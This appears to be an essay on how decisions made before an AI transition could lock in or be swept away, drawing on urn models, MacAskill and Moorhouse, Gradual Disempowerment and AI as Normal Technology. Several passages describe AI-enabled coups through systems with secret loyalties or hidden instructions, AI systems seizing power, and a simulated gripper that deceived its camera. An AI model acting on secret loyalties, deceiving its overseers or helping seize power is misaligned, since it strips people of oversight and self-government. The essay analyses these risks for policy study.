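Some choices not only last but spread, because each person who adopts them gives the next person a reason to do the same. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history website EH.net, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway if more of the lines it connects to use the same one. Government agencies that exchange records of automated decisions might similarly want whatever format the other agencies already use.

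In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process and showed that random events can commit an economy to a technology that isn't necessarily the most efficient one. People can't predict which technology will win from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and standard taxes and subsidies don't easily dislodge it afterwards. People's expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the lock-in.

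The simplest model of this kind is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back along with another of the same colour. *History Matters* gives the chance of drawing blue after *r* draws, of which *k* were blue, as (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2). Before the first draw, red's final share is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, so its expected value is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and red's expected final share rises to 2/3.

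A draw matters much less when the urn already holds many balls. If it starts with fifty of each colour, a red first draw raises red's expected share only to 51/101, or about 0.505. The chance that red eventually has the majority rises from 50 to 54 per cent, compared with 75 per cent after a red first draw from the small urn. A government that writes the first rules for AI officials may have an influence like that of an early draw from the small urn, while amending a long-established constitution is probably closer to a draw from the large one.

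In the urn model, a hundred draws have the same effect whether they take a week or a century, so the pace of the transition can matter only by changing the number of draws before the handover. That number may be about the same in a sudden and a gradual transition if each draw represents an agency's decision to buy an AI system. But if each draw represents an annual budget, a forty-year transition contains eight times as many draws as a five-year one.

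The first draw's expected effect stays at 2/3 however many rounds follow, but more rounds leave less room for anyone else to influence the result. On average, two-thirds of the original variance in red's final share remains after one draw, and a tenth remains after eighteen. Under the definition of lock-in as a lasting fall in uncertainty, the urn locks in gradually over its early rounds.

In an urn without reinforcement, a coin toss decides the colour of each new ball. If the first toss comes up red, red's expected share after a hundred tosses is just 0.505, and it keeps falling towards 1/2. Reinforcement prevents the effect of an early choice from fading in this way.

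Real processes could lie anywhere between these cases, or beyond them. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general model, in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the current share of black balls. If a colour with 60 per cent of the balls gets more than 60 per cent of the new ones, and this advantage increases with the size of the lead, an early lead can grow until one colour has nearly all the balls. In that case, the first few agencies to adopt a record format could determine which format the whole government uses.

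It is very hard to tell from records whether an early decision caused a later outcome. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for every model in which early success causes later success, there is one in which some competitors were simply better from the start that predicts the same records over time, and vice versa. For example, in a Pólya urn, each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same color. This produces exactly the same pattern of draws as tossing a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand and never changed. Yet adding a red ball to the urn early on makes later red draws likelier, while setting one coin toss to heads has no effect on later tosses. So when a record format wins after an early lead, the history of adoptions alone can't show whether the first agency's choice mattered or the format would have won anyway. An experimenter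 could find out by assigning early adopters at random, but governments rarely choose their institutions that way.

### Lock-in escape velocity

People in power can deliberately reinforce an early advantage, whereas an urn reinforces early draws without anyone trying to protect them. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to never fall back.

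He gives no figures for the chance of failure, but invented figures can illustrate what the idea requires. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first term, and that this chance halves each term. Their chance of surviving the first three terms is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975, or about 0.83, and it levels off at about 0.81 as more terms pass. More than half of the total risk falls in the first term. If the chance of failure instead stays at 10 per cent in every term, the chance of survival falls to 0.35 after ten terms and tends to zero.

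To reach escape velocity in the strict sense, leaders need their risk of losing power to fall fast enough from one term to the next. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first term, half of 10 per cent in the second, a third of 10 per cent in the third, and so on. Their chance of staying in power still tends to zero, but so slowly that it is about 0.74 after ten terms. If each term lasts twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, ten terms take more than ten thousand years, so leaders who never reached escape velocity could still outlast every government in history.

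Entrenchment can increase in scope as well as duration. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also from 2025, MacAskill suggests that a group with no long-term plan might first secure only its own position and later start to fix particular laws or values. This would help preserve a law from 2026 only if the group wanted to keep it.

The same process could serve better ends. MacAskill gives the example of a country that leads in AI and pauses development of the most advanced systems for one month. Its decision-makers may then see that they need more time and extend the pause by another month, then by several. He thinks a country could more plausibly agree to this than to a pause of several decades announced at the start. Similarly, a one-month constitutional convention could adopt a constitution for one year and renegotiate it afterwards.

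The effect of the transition's pace on a policy's chance of lasting depends on when its supporters gain the means to reduce their risk of losing power. Suppose a coalition that supports some policy has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each five-year term. Its chance of staying in power until the handover is 0.90 if the transition takes five years, or one term. If the transition takes forty years, or eight terms, and nothing reduces the risk, the chance falls to 0.43. But if each stage of automation gives the coalition new tools in time to halve the risk from one term to the next, the chance over eight terms is 0.81. Its opponents might get the tools first, in which case the risk would rise with each term.

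## Does a sudden transition preserve earlier decisions or sweep them away?

People who think a sudden transition would preserve earlier decisions and people who think it would sweep them away both start from the shortage of time. In a three-year transition, a law's opponents would have little time to repeal it, and its supporters little time to fix it if it stopped working.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, perhaps in just a few. To show how this could affect decision-making, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has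 twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier course of action.

People can't think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, so speeding up technology tenfold wouldn't simply produce the same history in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second comparison, in which the century's technology arrives at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Nobody knows whether AI will cause an acceleration like this. If it does, what happens to existing laws and institutions?

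### Why earlier decisions might survive

A sudden transition includes fewer of the elections and retirements that can end a law. Americans held 25 presidential elections between 1925 and 2025, but a three-year transition might include one or none.

Counting the opportunities to change a law leaves out how much pressure builds up before each one. A government that takes office in the middle of the transition might have decades' worth of reasons to rewrite existing laws. A parliament can also repeal a law in a week if it badly wants to. So the shortage of elections during a sudden transition mainly protects laws that nobody has a pressing reason to change.

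Earlier decisions might also survive because people couldn't build new institutions in time and would have to use the ones they had. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one reason may have been a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. If they are right, a rule meant for ordinary times still set the timetable in an emergency. They also expect that new treaties and institutions will still take years to negotiate, even with help from superintelligent AI. The last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years with almost no changes, and they expect governments to make major new ones by around 2027. Companies that start mining asteroids during a sudden transition might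 still be working under those new agreements.

Their own replay contains a counterexample, though. In the sped-up version, governments set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union within eight months, which corresponds to less than seven years in real time. Governments can evidently rebuild much of the international order quite fast after a big enough shock. Seven years is still longer than a sudden transition would last, and the founders were motivated by a world war, so the example weakens the argument without refuting it.

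Earlier decisions may also survive a sudden transition because whoever leads in AI when it starts may still lead when it ends, and could then keep the laws and values they started with. This depends on how much advantage a small lead gives.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two countries' AI capability grows along the same curve, doubling every *D* months, but one country is *L* months behind. The leader's capability is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lag puts the leader 19 per cent ahead (2^(3/12) = 1.19). If it doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader eight times as capable (2³ = 8).

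| Capability doubles every | Ratio for a 1-month lag | Ratio for a 3-month lag | Ratio for a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

In every row, the follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader, but the rows differ in how much the leader can do in that time. A country that is 19 per cent ahead probably can't do much that its rival can't answer, whereas one that is eight times ahead might be able to take something that the follower will never get back.

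"Capability" has no natural unit, so an eightfold ratio means only that the leader has eight times as much of whatever is doubling. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that effective training compute, the computation used to train an AI system adjusted for better algorithms, was growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a three-month lead gives the leader about 1.8 times as much effective compute, but that doesn't make its system 1.8 times as good at winning a war or an election.

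If a leader stays a fixed time ahead of a follower, the ratio between their economies is constant when the doubling time is constant, but rises when growth speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size at time *t* is exp(*t*²). A leader one unit of time ahead then has an economy exp(2*t* + 1) times as large as the follower's, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could turn into large gaps in power if AI progress became self-accelerating. Its rough calibration suggests that progress is not yet self-accelerating.

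The calculation also assumes that the lag is fixed in calendar time. That makes sense if the follower is waiting for a power station or a chip factory, but much less if the follower can steal the leader's system. If a thief copies the files a day after the leader finishes training, the ratio is about 1.02 even when capability doubles every month. Imitation could shorten the lag too, because a follower who sees that a method works doesn't have to try the ones that failed. If faster AI also speeds up imitation, the follower might always be a quarter of a doubling behind. That would be three months when capability doubles yearly and about a week when it doubles monthly, and the ratio would be 1.19 in both cases.

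Bottlenecks limit what the leader can do with an advantage. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes them just as long. An agent nine times as good at choosing finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast, depending on the scenario, and its advantage was smallest when few of the available hypotheses were useless. Even an agent that always chose the best option needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital tests that took a hundredth as long. Luuk ran the simulations on an artificial landscape and chose its parameters, so the results don't predict how long a real laboratory would take. They illustrate how a leader with an eightfold advantage in thinking might have a much smaller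 one in developing weapons or medicines that require slow physical tests.

Nuclear weapons could also protect a follower. A country that is eight times behind in AI may still be able to destroy the leader's cities, which limits what the leader can demand. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a highly effective missile defence would remove this protection, and that a country might attack first if it saw that its rival was about to gain one. A war between major powers would put almost every earlier decision on both sides at risk.

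A leader that wants to stay ahead after growth slows therefore has to turn its temporary advantage into a durable one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations before others see their value, file patents on an unprecedented scale, build solar farms on the high seas, or shape international rules while it still has influence. These steps would preserve the leader's position, but not necessarily the laws it started with.

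### Why they might not

A law can stay in force after the circumstances it was meant for have disappeared. Suppose a country's constitution guarantees one person, one vote, and the country later extends political rights to AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving every running copy of a system one vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. The guarantee's wording would be the same, but elections would no longer reflect what most citizens wanted.

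A parliament with twenty years might find a better rule, while a sudden transition may preserve the existing one because there is too little time to replace it. But Cunningham and colleagues fear that regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures would fall behind if AI capability accelerated quickly. They raise this as a possibility, without estimating how likely it is, and their economic models don't include it. If institutions are too slow for anyone to replace them during the transition, they may also be too slow to do their jobs. They could then continue to exist formally but have very little effect, and it would be misleading to say that the decisions behind them had lasted.

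Some people might also become powerful enough to ignore the law. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary spike in actual power, which they could use to capture institutions. Leaders with an unusual advantage for six months could appoint loyal judges and change the election rules, then keep power by ordinary means after the advantage ended.

In the extreme case, a few people might use AI to take over a government. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar were concerned about AI systems loyal to a leader personally, secret loyalties hidden in a system, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, describes a hypothetical company executive who gets unrestricted access to the next system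 along with a few trusted researchers. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but this small group might not need anyone else if its AI system were sufficiently advanced. An outsider or a disloyal employee who stole the system might be able to seize power in the same way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of people using AI to seize power to arrive earlier than the risk of AI systems seizing power for themselves, because a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power. They add that a more capable AI system might not be able to put things right later, because the people who had seized power would control it.

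A sudden transition makes a coup easier because the group with the newest system would have a larger advantage over everyone else, by the arithmetic above, and courts and legislatures would have less time to notice and respond. In a gradual transition, the police, the opposition and rival companies would be more likely to have comparable systems. These claims come from scenarios, however. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so there are no past cases for estimating how often one would succeed.

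### Work that matters only through the transition

A more general argument for erasure is that AI may soon achieve whatever earlier work would have achieved. Suppose that a charity spends ten years searching for new drugs without AI, and that AI then makes the search a thousand times faster. Patients who took the charity's drugs in those ten years benefited, but AI would soon have found the same drugs anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse use drug discovery as an example of work that makes a difference only until AI takes it over. If most of today's political work is like this, the only decisions that matter in the long run are those that change how the transition goes.

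MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to later AI systems. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late in the acceleration. But they argue that other problems can't wait, because they will arise before AI can help. These problems include attempts to seize power, highly destructive weapons, and damage to society's ability to reason together.

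MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some opportunities will close early. Countries are currently settling norms about autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. Politicians and company heads usually hold their posts for years, so elections and appointments shortly before the acceleration will largely determine who is in charge during it. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries that each have a chance of dominating the world might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of its resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. For these reasons, they want people to start work now on concentration of power, the lock-in of values, the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious, and the governance of space.

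Such a bargain would also have to hold after the uncertainty that made it possible ended. The winner would have the motive and the means to break it, so the countries would need a way to enforce it that didn't depend on the winner's goodwill.

Other decisions may still have lasting effects, even if these are the most important ones to make now. A border treaty signed in 2026 might have no influence on how the transition goes and still determine which government rules a valley in 2060. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that some work can't wait, but that doesn't imply that all other work is pointless.

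### Rules and starting positions

Political scientists who study how institutions change use the term "critical juncture", which Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined in a 2007 article as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome of interest. The period is short relative to how long the effects last, so three years of choices that determine how a country is governed for a century could qualify. During a critical juncture, the usual constraints on powerful people loosen and more options become realistic, but the options narrow again afterwards.

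For Capoccia and Kelemen, a period in which people seriously consider replacing an institution is a critical juncture for that institution, even if they decide to keep it. The same period need not be a critical juncture for every other institution in the country. A sudden transition could be one for the army and the courts while local planning rules carry on much as before.

If a sudden transition is a critical juncture, whether earlier laws survive depends unusually heavily on what a few people choose during those years. Earlier rules constrain these people less than usual, but earlier events still determined who they are, what they want, and what resources they have. A sudden transition could therefore sweep away many earlier rules and still leave the future heavily dependent on the past.

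MacAskill discusses a similar case in his Forethought essay on path dependence. He asks whether it matters if the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence that reliably does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition, but he thinks that which country wins could still make a lasting difference to how good the future is. If so, today's balance between the two countries could matter even if almost none of their current law survives.

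MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia as a historical parallel to make a point about space. Russia grew from a modest regional state in the mid-1500s to an empire with about fifty times the territory by 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Revolutions have since replaced its government and most of its laws, but the modern state is still powerful, largely because of the land it inherited. Someone in 1600 who wanted to influence today's Russia would have done better to change its borders than its laws, although they could hardly have foreseen whether the result would be good.

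Starting positions don't always last either. England, for example, lost its early industrial lead. Rules and starting positions are also hard to separate, because rules help create positions. An election law determines who is president when the transition starts, and a merger rule may determine whether a country has one leading AI company or five. Both laws could disappear during the transition, after they have already had their most important effect.

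### An oversight law two years before the handover

An invented case shows how the arguments apply to a single decision. In 2030, AI systems' share of a country's economic and political work starts to rise. In 2031, its parliament passes an AI oversight law with two main provisions. Companies must submit every new AI system to a national agency, which tests it for six months before release. The agency may also inspect unreleased systems inside the companies to check who has access to them and whether anybody has given them hidden instructions. The handover comes in 2033.

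The law has a good chance of still being in force in 2033, since at most one general election falls between its passage and the handover. If its chance of repeal is 3 per cent a year, it has a 94 per cent chance of lasting the two years. The agency will have hired staff by then, and ministries buying AI systems in a hurry will probably refer to its certificates in their contracts because no other standard is available.

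But the testing provision may not have much effect by that time. If capability doubles once a year, the newest system is only 1.41 times as capable as one that has just completed its six-month test. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Ministers would then be under strong pressure to grant exemptions. Companies could also avoid the tests by using their best systems internally instead of releasing them. The law would remain on the statute book, so anyone who counted repeals would wrongly record it as a success.

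The agency might try to use AI to test faster, but it might have to test new systems with older tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful systems already available to the public.

Luuk's simulations suggest a more hopeful outcome for the testing provision. When he made some steps towards progress wait for official authorisation, a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one in the digital scenario fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time. An enforced testing rule could therefore limit a leader more as AI improves, though the leader would also have more to gain from getting rid of it.

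Politics can also delay AI companies without any special law. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If computing power remains a bottleneck, such opposition could delay a company that has found a way around the testing agency.

The inspection provision could have a lasting effect in a different way. Suppose that in 2032 an inspector discovers that an executive has secretly instructed an unreleased system to obey him, and the police arrest him before he can use it. The country then reaches the handover with its elected government in place, and repealing the law in 2034 would not undo that. But if the agency has no engineers who can recognise a hidden instruction, or if the president is part of the plot, the provision will probably fail and the rest of the law will be lost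 too.

Now suppose that the testing rule puts the country's companies three months behind foreign competitors. This delay matters little if AI capabilities double every year, but if they double every month, the competitors become eight times as capable. Unless theft, imitation, bottlenecks or deterrence close the gap, the law's longest-lasting effect could be to help a country with no oversight law become dominant. That effect would be persistent and contingent on the law, but the opposite of what parliament intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar warning about rules that slow AI development, which they think would probably need international agreement to work. How a country in a close race drafts the inspection powers and negotiates with its rivals may therefore matter more than whether the law is still in force in 2033.

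## Does a gradual transition wear earlier decisions down or build on them?

If the country with the AI oversight law reaches the handover in 2070 instead of 2033, eight or nine newly elected parliaments will have had a chance to repeal the law, each knowing more about AI than the one that passed it. But two generations of inspectors will also have made their careers at the testing agency, and ministries, courts and insurers will have organised their work around its certificates. A determined minister might have been able to abolish the agency in a month in 2032, but by 2060 few people might know how the country would manage without it.

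### Later people know more and decide last

Most of the effects of smooth AI progress that Garfinkel described to Lempel and colleagues in 2020 would help later people. He contrasted smooth progress with the "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly appears with roughly human abilities. If AI systems learn to do a few more tasks every year, people can extrapolate, just as they can be confident that computers won't be 10,000 times faster tomorrow. They can then do useful work in advance and have institutions ready. Garfinkel didn't think this would solve everything, since governments know that the climate is changing and still aren't dealing with it adequately. But he thought people were much better off knowing roughly how much the climate would change, and by when, than they would be if they woke up one day to a completely different one.

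Climate policy also shows how foresight can affect early decisions. At Kyoto in 1997, governments agreed on binding emission targets for rich countries. By 2015 they had moved to the national pledges of the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto targets did not last, but the 1992 framework convention underlying both agreements still provides the forum for yearly negotiations.

Garfinkel also expected smooth progress to reveal problems while they were still small. He recalled a simulated robotic gripper that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to handle the object. If many systems with a similar tendency to deceive are used throughout the economy, people should notice well before any of them controls something vital. They can test remedies on crude systems, adapt those remedies to better systems, and use AI tools to check other AI systems. He expected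 some techniques to be replaced, but would have been surprised if none of the early ones carried over.

He put the chance of a very large jump in capability below 10 per cent, a figure he described as somewhat made up. He thought that if the world did eventually start to change much faster, there was a less than 5 per cent chance that the shift would take two years or less. He was discussing whether people could avoid accidents with AI, and he did not apply these estimates to his own question about lock-in. But they are relevant to it, because a gradual transition gives people many opportunities to discover that a rule from the 2020s was a mistake.

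The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this kind of adaptation more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think mistakes are one reason it will take so long. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in the tests but didn't help with patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations let AI make important decisions only after it has been reliable in less important ones. In their view, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners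 would shut it down and redesign it.

Rules can adapt in the same way. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

This depends on people being able to trace harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with transport. When a car or an aircraft fails, investigators can usually find out why, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. In a gradual transition, a bad rule about AI tutors might last for decades because its effects on children would appear slowly and be hard to separate from those of other causes.

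Governments may also fail to use the time they have. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, warns that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may end up needing more onerous and less effective measures. Governments also may not be able to tell from Garfinkel's trends what to prepare for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee, without the "false comfort of prediction". Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants only that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, and denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

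Later work may also achieve whatever early work would have achieved, and a longer transition allows more time for it. If effort on an AI policy question grows by 20 per cent a year, the first year's work makes up 13 per cent of the total over a five-year transition, but only 0.014 per cent over a forty-year one.

However, early work can have more influence than its share of the total effort suggests. Someone might spend a week drafting the first version of a treaty and set the terms for thirty years of negotiation. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that early work could have this advantage because few people are thinking about a distant problem and the issue hasn't yet become politicised. He also saw that it might fail, because if the big changes are decades away, the technology and institutions may be so different by then that people today lack the right concepts for discussing them.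 MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that some problems can't wait in any case, and a review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI is causing now, such as deepfakes.

Adaptation can also preserve a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who call a system resilient if it changes under stress in ways that preserve its core values and functions. If the essential content of the oversight law was that nobody sells a powerful system that an independent body hasn't tested, the law could survive eight rewrites, and might not have survived without them, but if it was that every system must be tested for six months, it may be gone by 2040.

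### Each step takes the last one as given

Later lawmakers can change the rules they inherit, but by then those rules have staff, contracts and budgets, and citizens have made plans assuming they will continue. Early rules can therefore make some later decisions more likely than others.

Earlier decisions can also limit which options people consider. Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise stress adaptation, warn that regulation tends to create or harden categories and may freeze products and business models too early. If a law recognises only two kinds of official decision, fully automated and reviewed by a person, companies have little reason to develop anything in between, such as a system that refers only doubtful cases to a person. After twenty years the two categories might seem natural, because the law has discouraged the alternatives that would have made them look crude.

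Political scientists have studied how small steps can transform an institution while it formally stays in place. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) described several such processes, and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) developed the account. The three that matter most here are layering, drift and conversion.

Layering happens when people add new rules on top of or beside old ones. For example, a country might give everyone who is refused a benefit the right to appeal to a human judge, which takes nine months. A later government leaves that right alone but adds an optional AI appeal that takes a day. Within a generation, hardly anyone appeals to a judge, the court loses most of its funding, and the wait for a judge grows to two years.

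In drift, a rule stays the same while the world changes, so the rule's effect changes too. A law might require a licence for any AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. After five years, a developer can match a system that was once right at the threshold using 1/243 of the computation. If the amount falls to four-fifths each year instead, matching that system still takes about a third of the original computation after five years. A parliament that revises the threshold every five years can keep up reasonably well with the slower change but not at all with the faster one, so a gradual transition gives some protection against drift.

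Conversion means turning an existing institution to a new purpose. For example, a parliament might create an agency to check whether official AI systems discriminate against minorities, with powers to inspect any system and order changes. Twenty years later, a government that dislikes criticism could leave the founding statute unchanged but appoint new directors, who use the same powers to make AI systems repeat the official view of recent history.

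Mahoney and Thelen argue that the way a rule changes depends on how easily its defenders can block changes and how much discretion officials have in applying it. If defenders can block repeal and officials have little discretion, opponents tend to layer new rules on top of the old one. If defenders can block changes but officials have wide discretion, the rule tends to drift. Conversion is more likely when officials have wide discretion and defenders are weak. A parliament that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal its AI law may therefore preserve the text but redirect its opponents' efforts. The requirement also makes it harder to adjust an outdated threshold.

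### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI in place of a person. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people and without a sudden jump in AI capability. The loss is gradual in the sense that it happens in many small steps, which could all happen within a fairly short transition.

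Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems have also needed human labour and thought to function, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

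Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want because workers spend those wages. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink as a share of all income, firms make more for whoever controls the rest. At first, people might be richer than ever even as they control a shrinking share of the economy. Later, they might struggle to afford necessities if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

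Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so a creed that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to run out of followers. If AI systems write much of what circulates, choose who sees it, and do much of the reading, ideas that are bad for people could still spread.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on work. A month-long general strike costs it about 5 per cent of a year's revenue, before counting the disruption. If taxes on AI companies' profits replace most of that revenue and the share from work falls to 6 per cent, the same strike costs it 0.5 per cent. If AI systems also run the ministries and the police, the government can ignore the strikers. They may still have the vote, but those in power have less reason to keep elections meaningful.

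People can usually use one of these systems to correct another, for example by asking the state to restrain companies or using public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that this will fail because pressure in each system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising. The resulting laws and attitudes favour more replacement, which makes the company richer. They think people's eventual loss of influence could be irreversible and might even end in human extinction, because people would no longer be able to claim the resources they need to stay alive and well.

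One objection is that earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, yet left most people better off. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that this happened because growing economies still needed people for other work, whereas AI could compete with people for the new jobs as well as the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise. They expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, and they expect market forces to preserve these jobs because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. If they are right, companies and states will still need people. But their prediction depends on human supervision continuing to save more money by reducing errors than it costs. If that stops being true, the same market forces will push people out of these jobs.

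People might also notice what was happening and stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that they would have to do so using the same systems that are changing. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compared many of the responses he had heard to a shell game. Asked what will keep the economy serving people, somebody answers that the state will regulate it. Asked what will keep the state serving people, they point to another institution, and so on, without explaining how all of these institutions could keep serving people at the same time.

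Other critics hope that AI systems that reliably do what their users want will be enough. Kulveit and his co-authors disagree, because a perfectly obedient system helps a firm cut staff and a ministry manage protests, so each user can get what they asked for while people in general lose influence. This reply seems right about isolated users but less convincing if nearly everybody has a loyal and very capable adviser. Such advisers could warn people about the trend and help them negotiate a way out, though it is unclear whether they would do so early enough.

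The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how much of a state's responsiveness comes from its need for labour. Norway seems to count against it, because the revenue from the large oil reserves it discovered in 1969 has not made its government indifferent to voters. But Norway was already a democracy by then, and it still needs its citizens to do almost everything other than produce oil. The example may mean that institutions survive a windfall if they were sound before it arrived. It can't show how they would fare if citizens' work had no value.

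If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, it becomes far more certain that people will have little influence, which counts as lock-in under the definition of a lasting fall in uncertainty. But nobody would have chosen that outcome, and it wouldn't preserve the laws of the 2020s. A right to vote or to bargain collectively might remain law but gradually lose almost all its effect. The outcome would also depend very little on most of today's decisions, because the same competitive pressures would push societies with different laws in the same direction.

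The exceptions are decisions that change the pressures themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, among other measures, taxing revenue from AI to support people and subsidise their participation in important kinds of work, restricting what AI systems may own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Such measures would probably be easiest to win while governments still needed voters. A tax passed early could help its supporters keep the influence they would need to defend it, but if the tax came late, few of its supporters might have any influence left.

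### Beliefs that come back as evidence

The cultural part of this argument is about how AI systems influence people, but people also influence AI systems, because developers train language models on what people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that these influences form a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with an air of authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the next round of data. They hypothesize that this entrenches existing opinions, including false ones. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, which is narrower than the definition given at the start.

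They first model the loop mathematically. Its *N* members, one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new but imprecise observation. The AI collects the users' current estimates and reports back a combined one. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier. So they count their own beliefs twice, then pass the inflated confidence back to the AI.

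Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how much weight the AI gives each user's confidence (λ₁) and how much each user gives the AI's (λ₂). Each time the users' confidence passes to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the returned confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially while new observations add evidence only at a steady rate, so the group becomes increasingly certain of something false. With a hundred users, this happens once λ₁ and λ₂ each exceed 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues set the number to 1.1, all fifteen of their numerical runs settled on a wrong answer. They caution that very large groups won't automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

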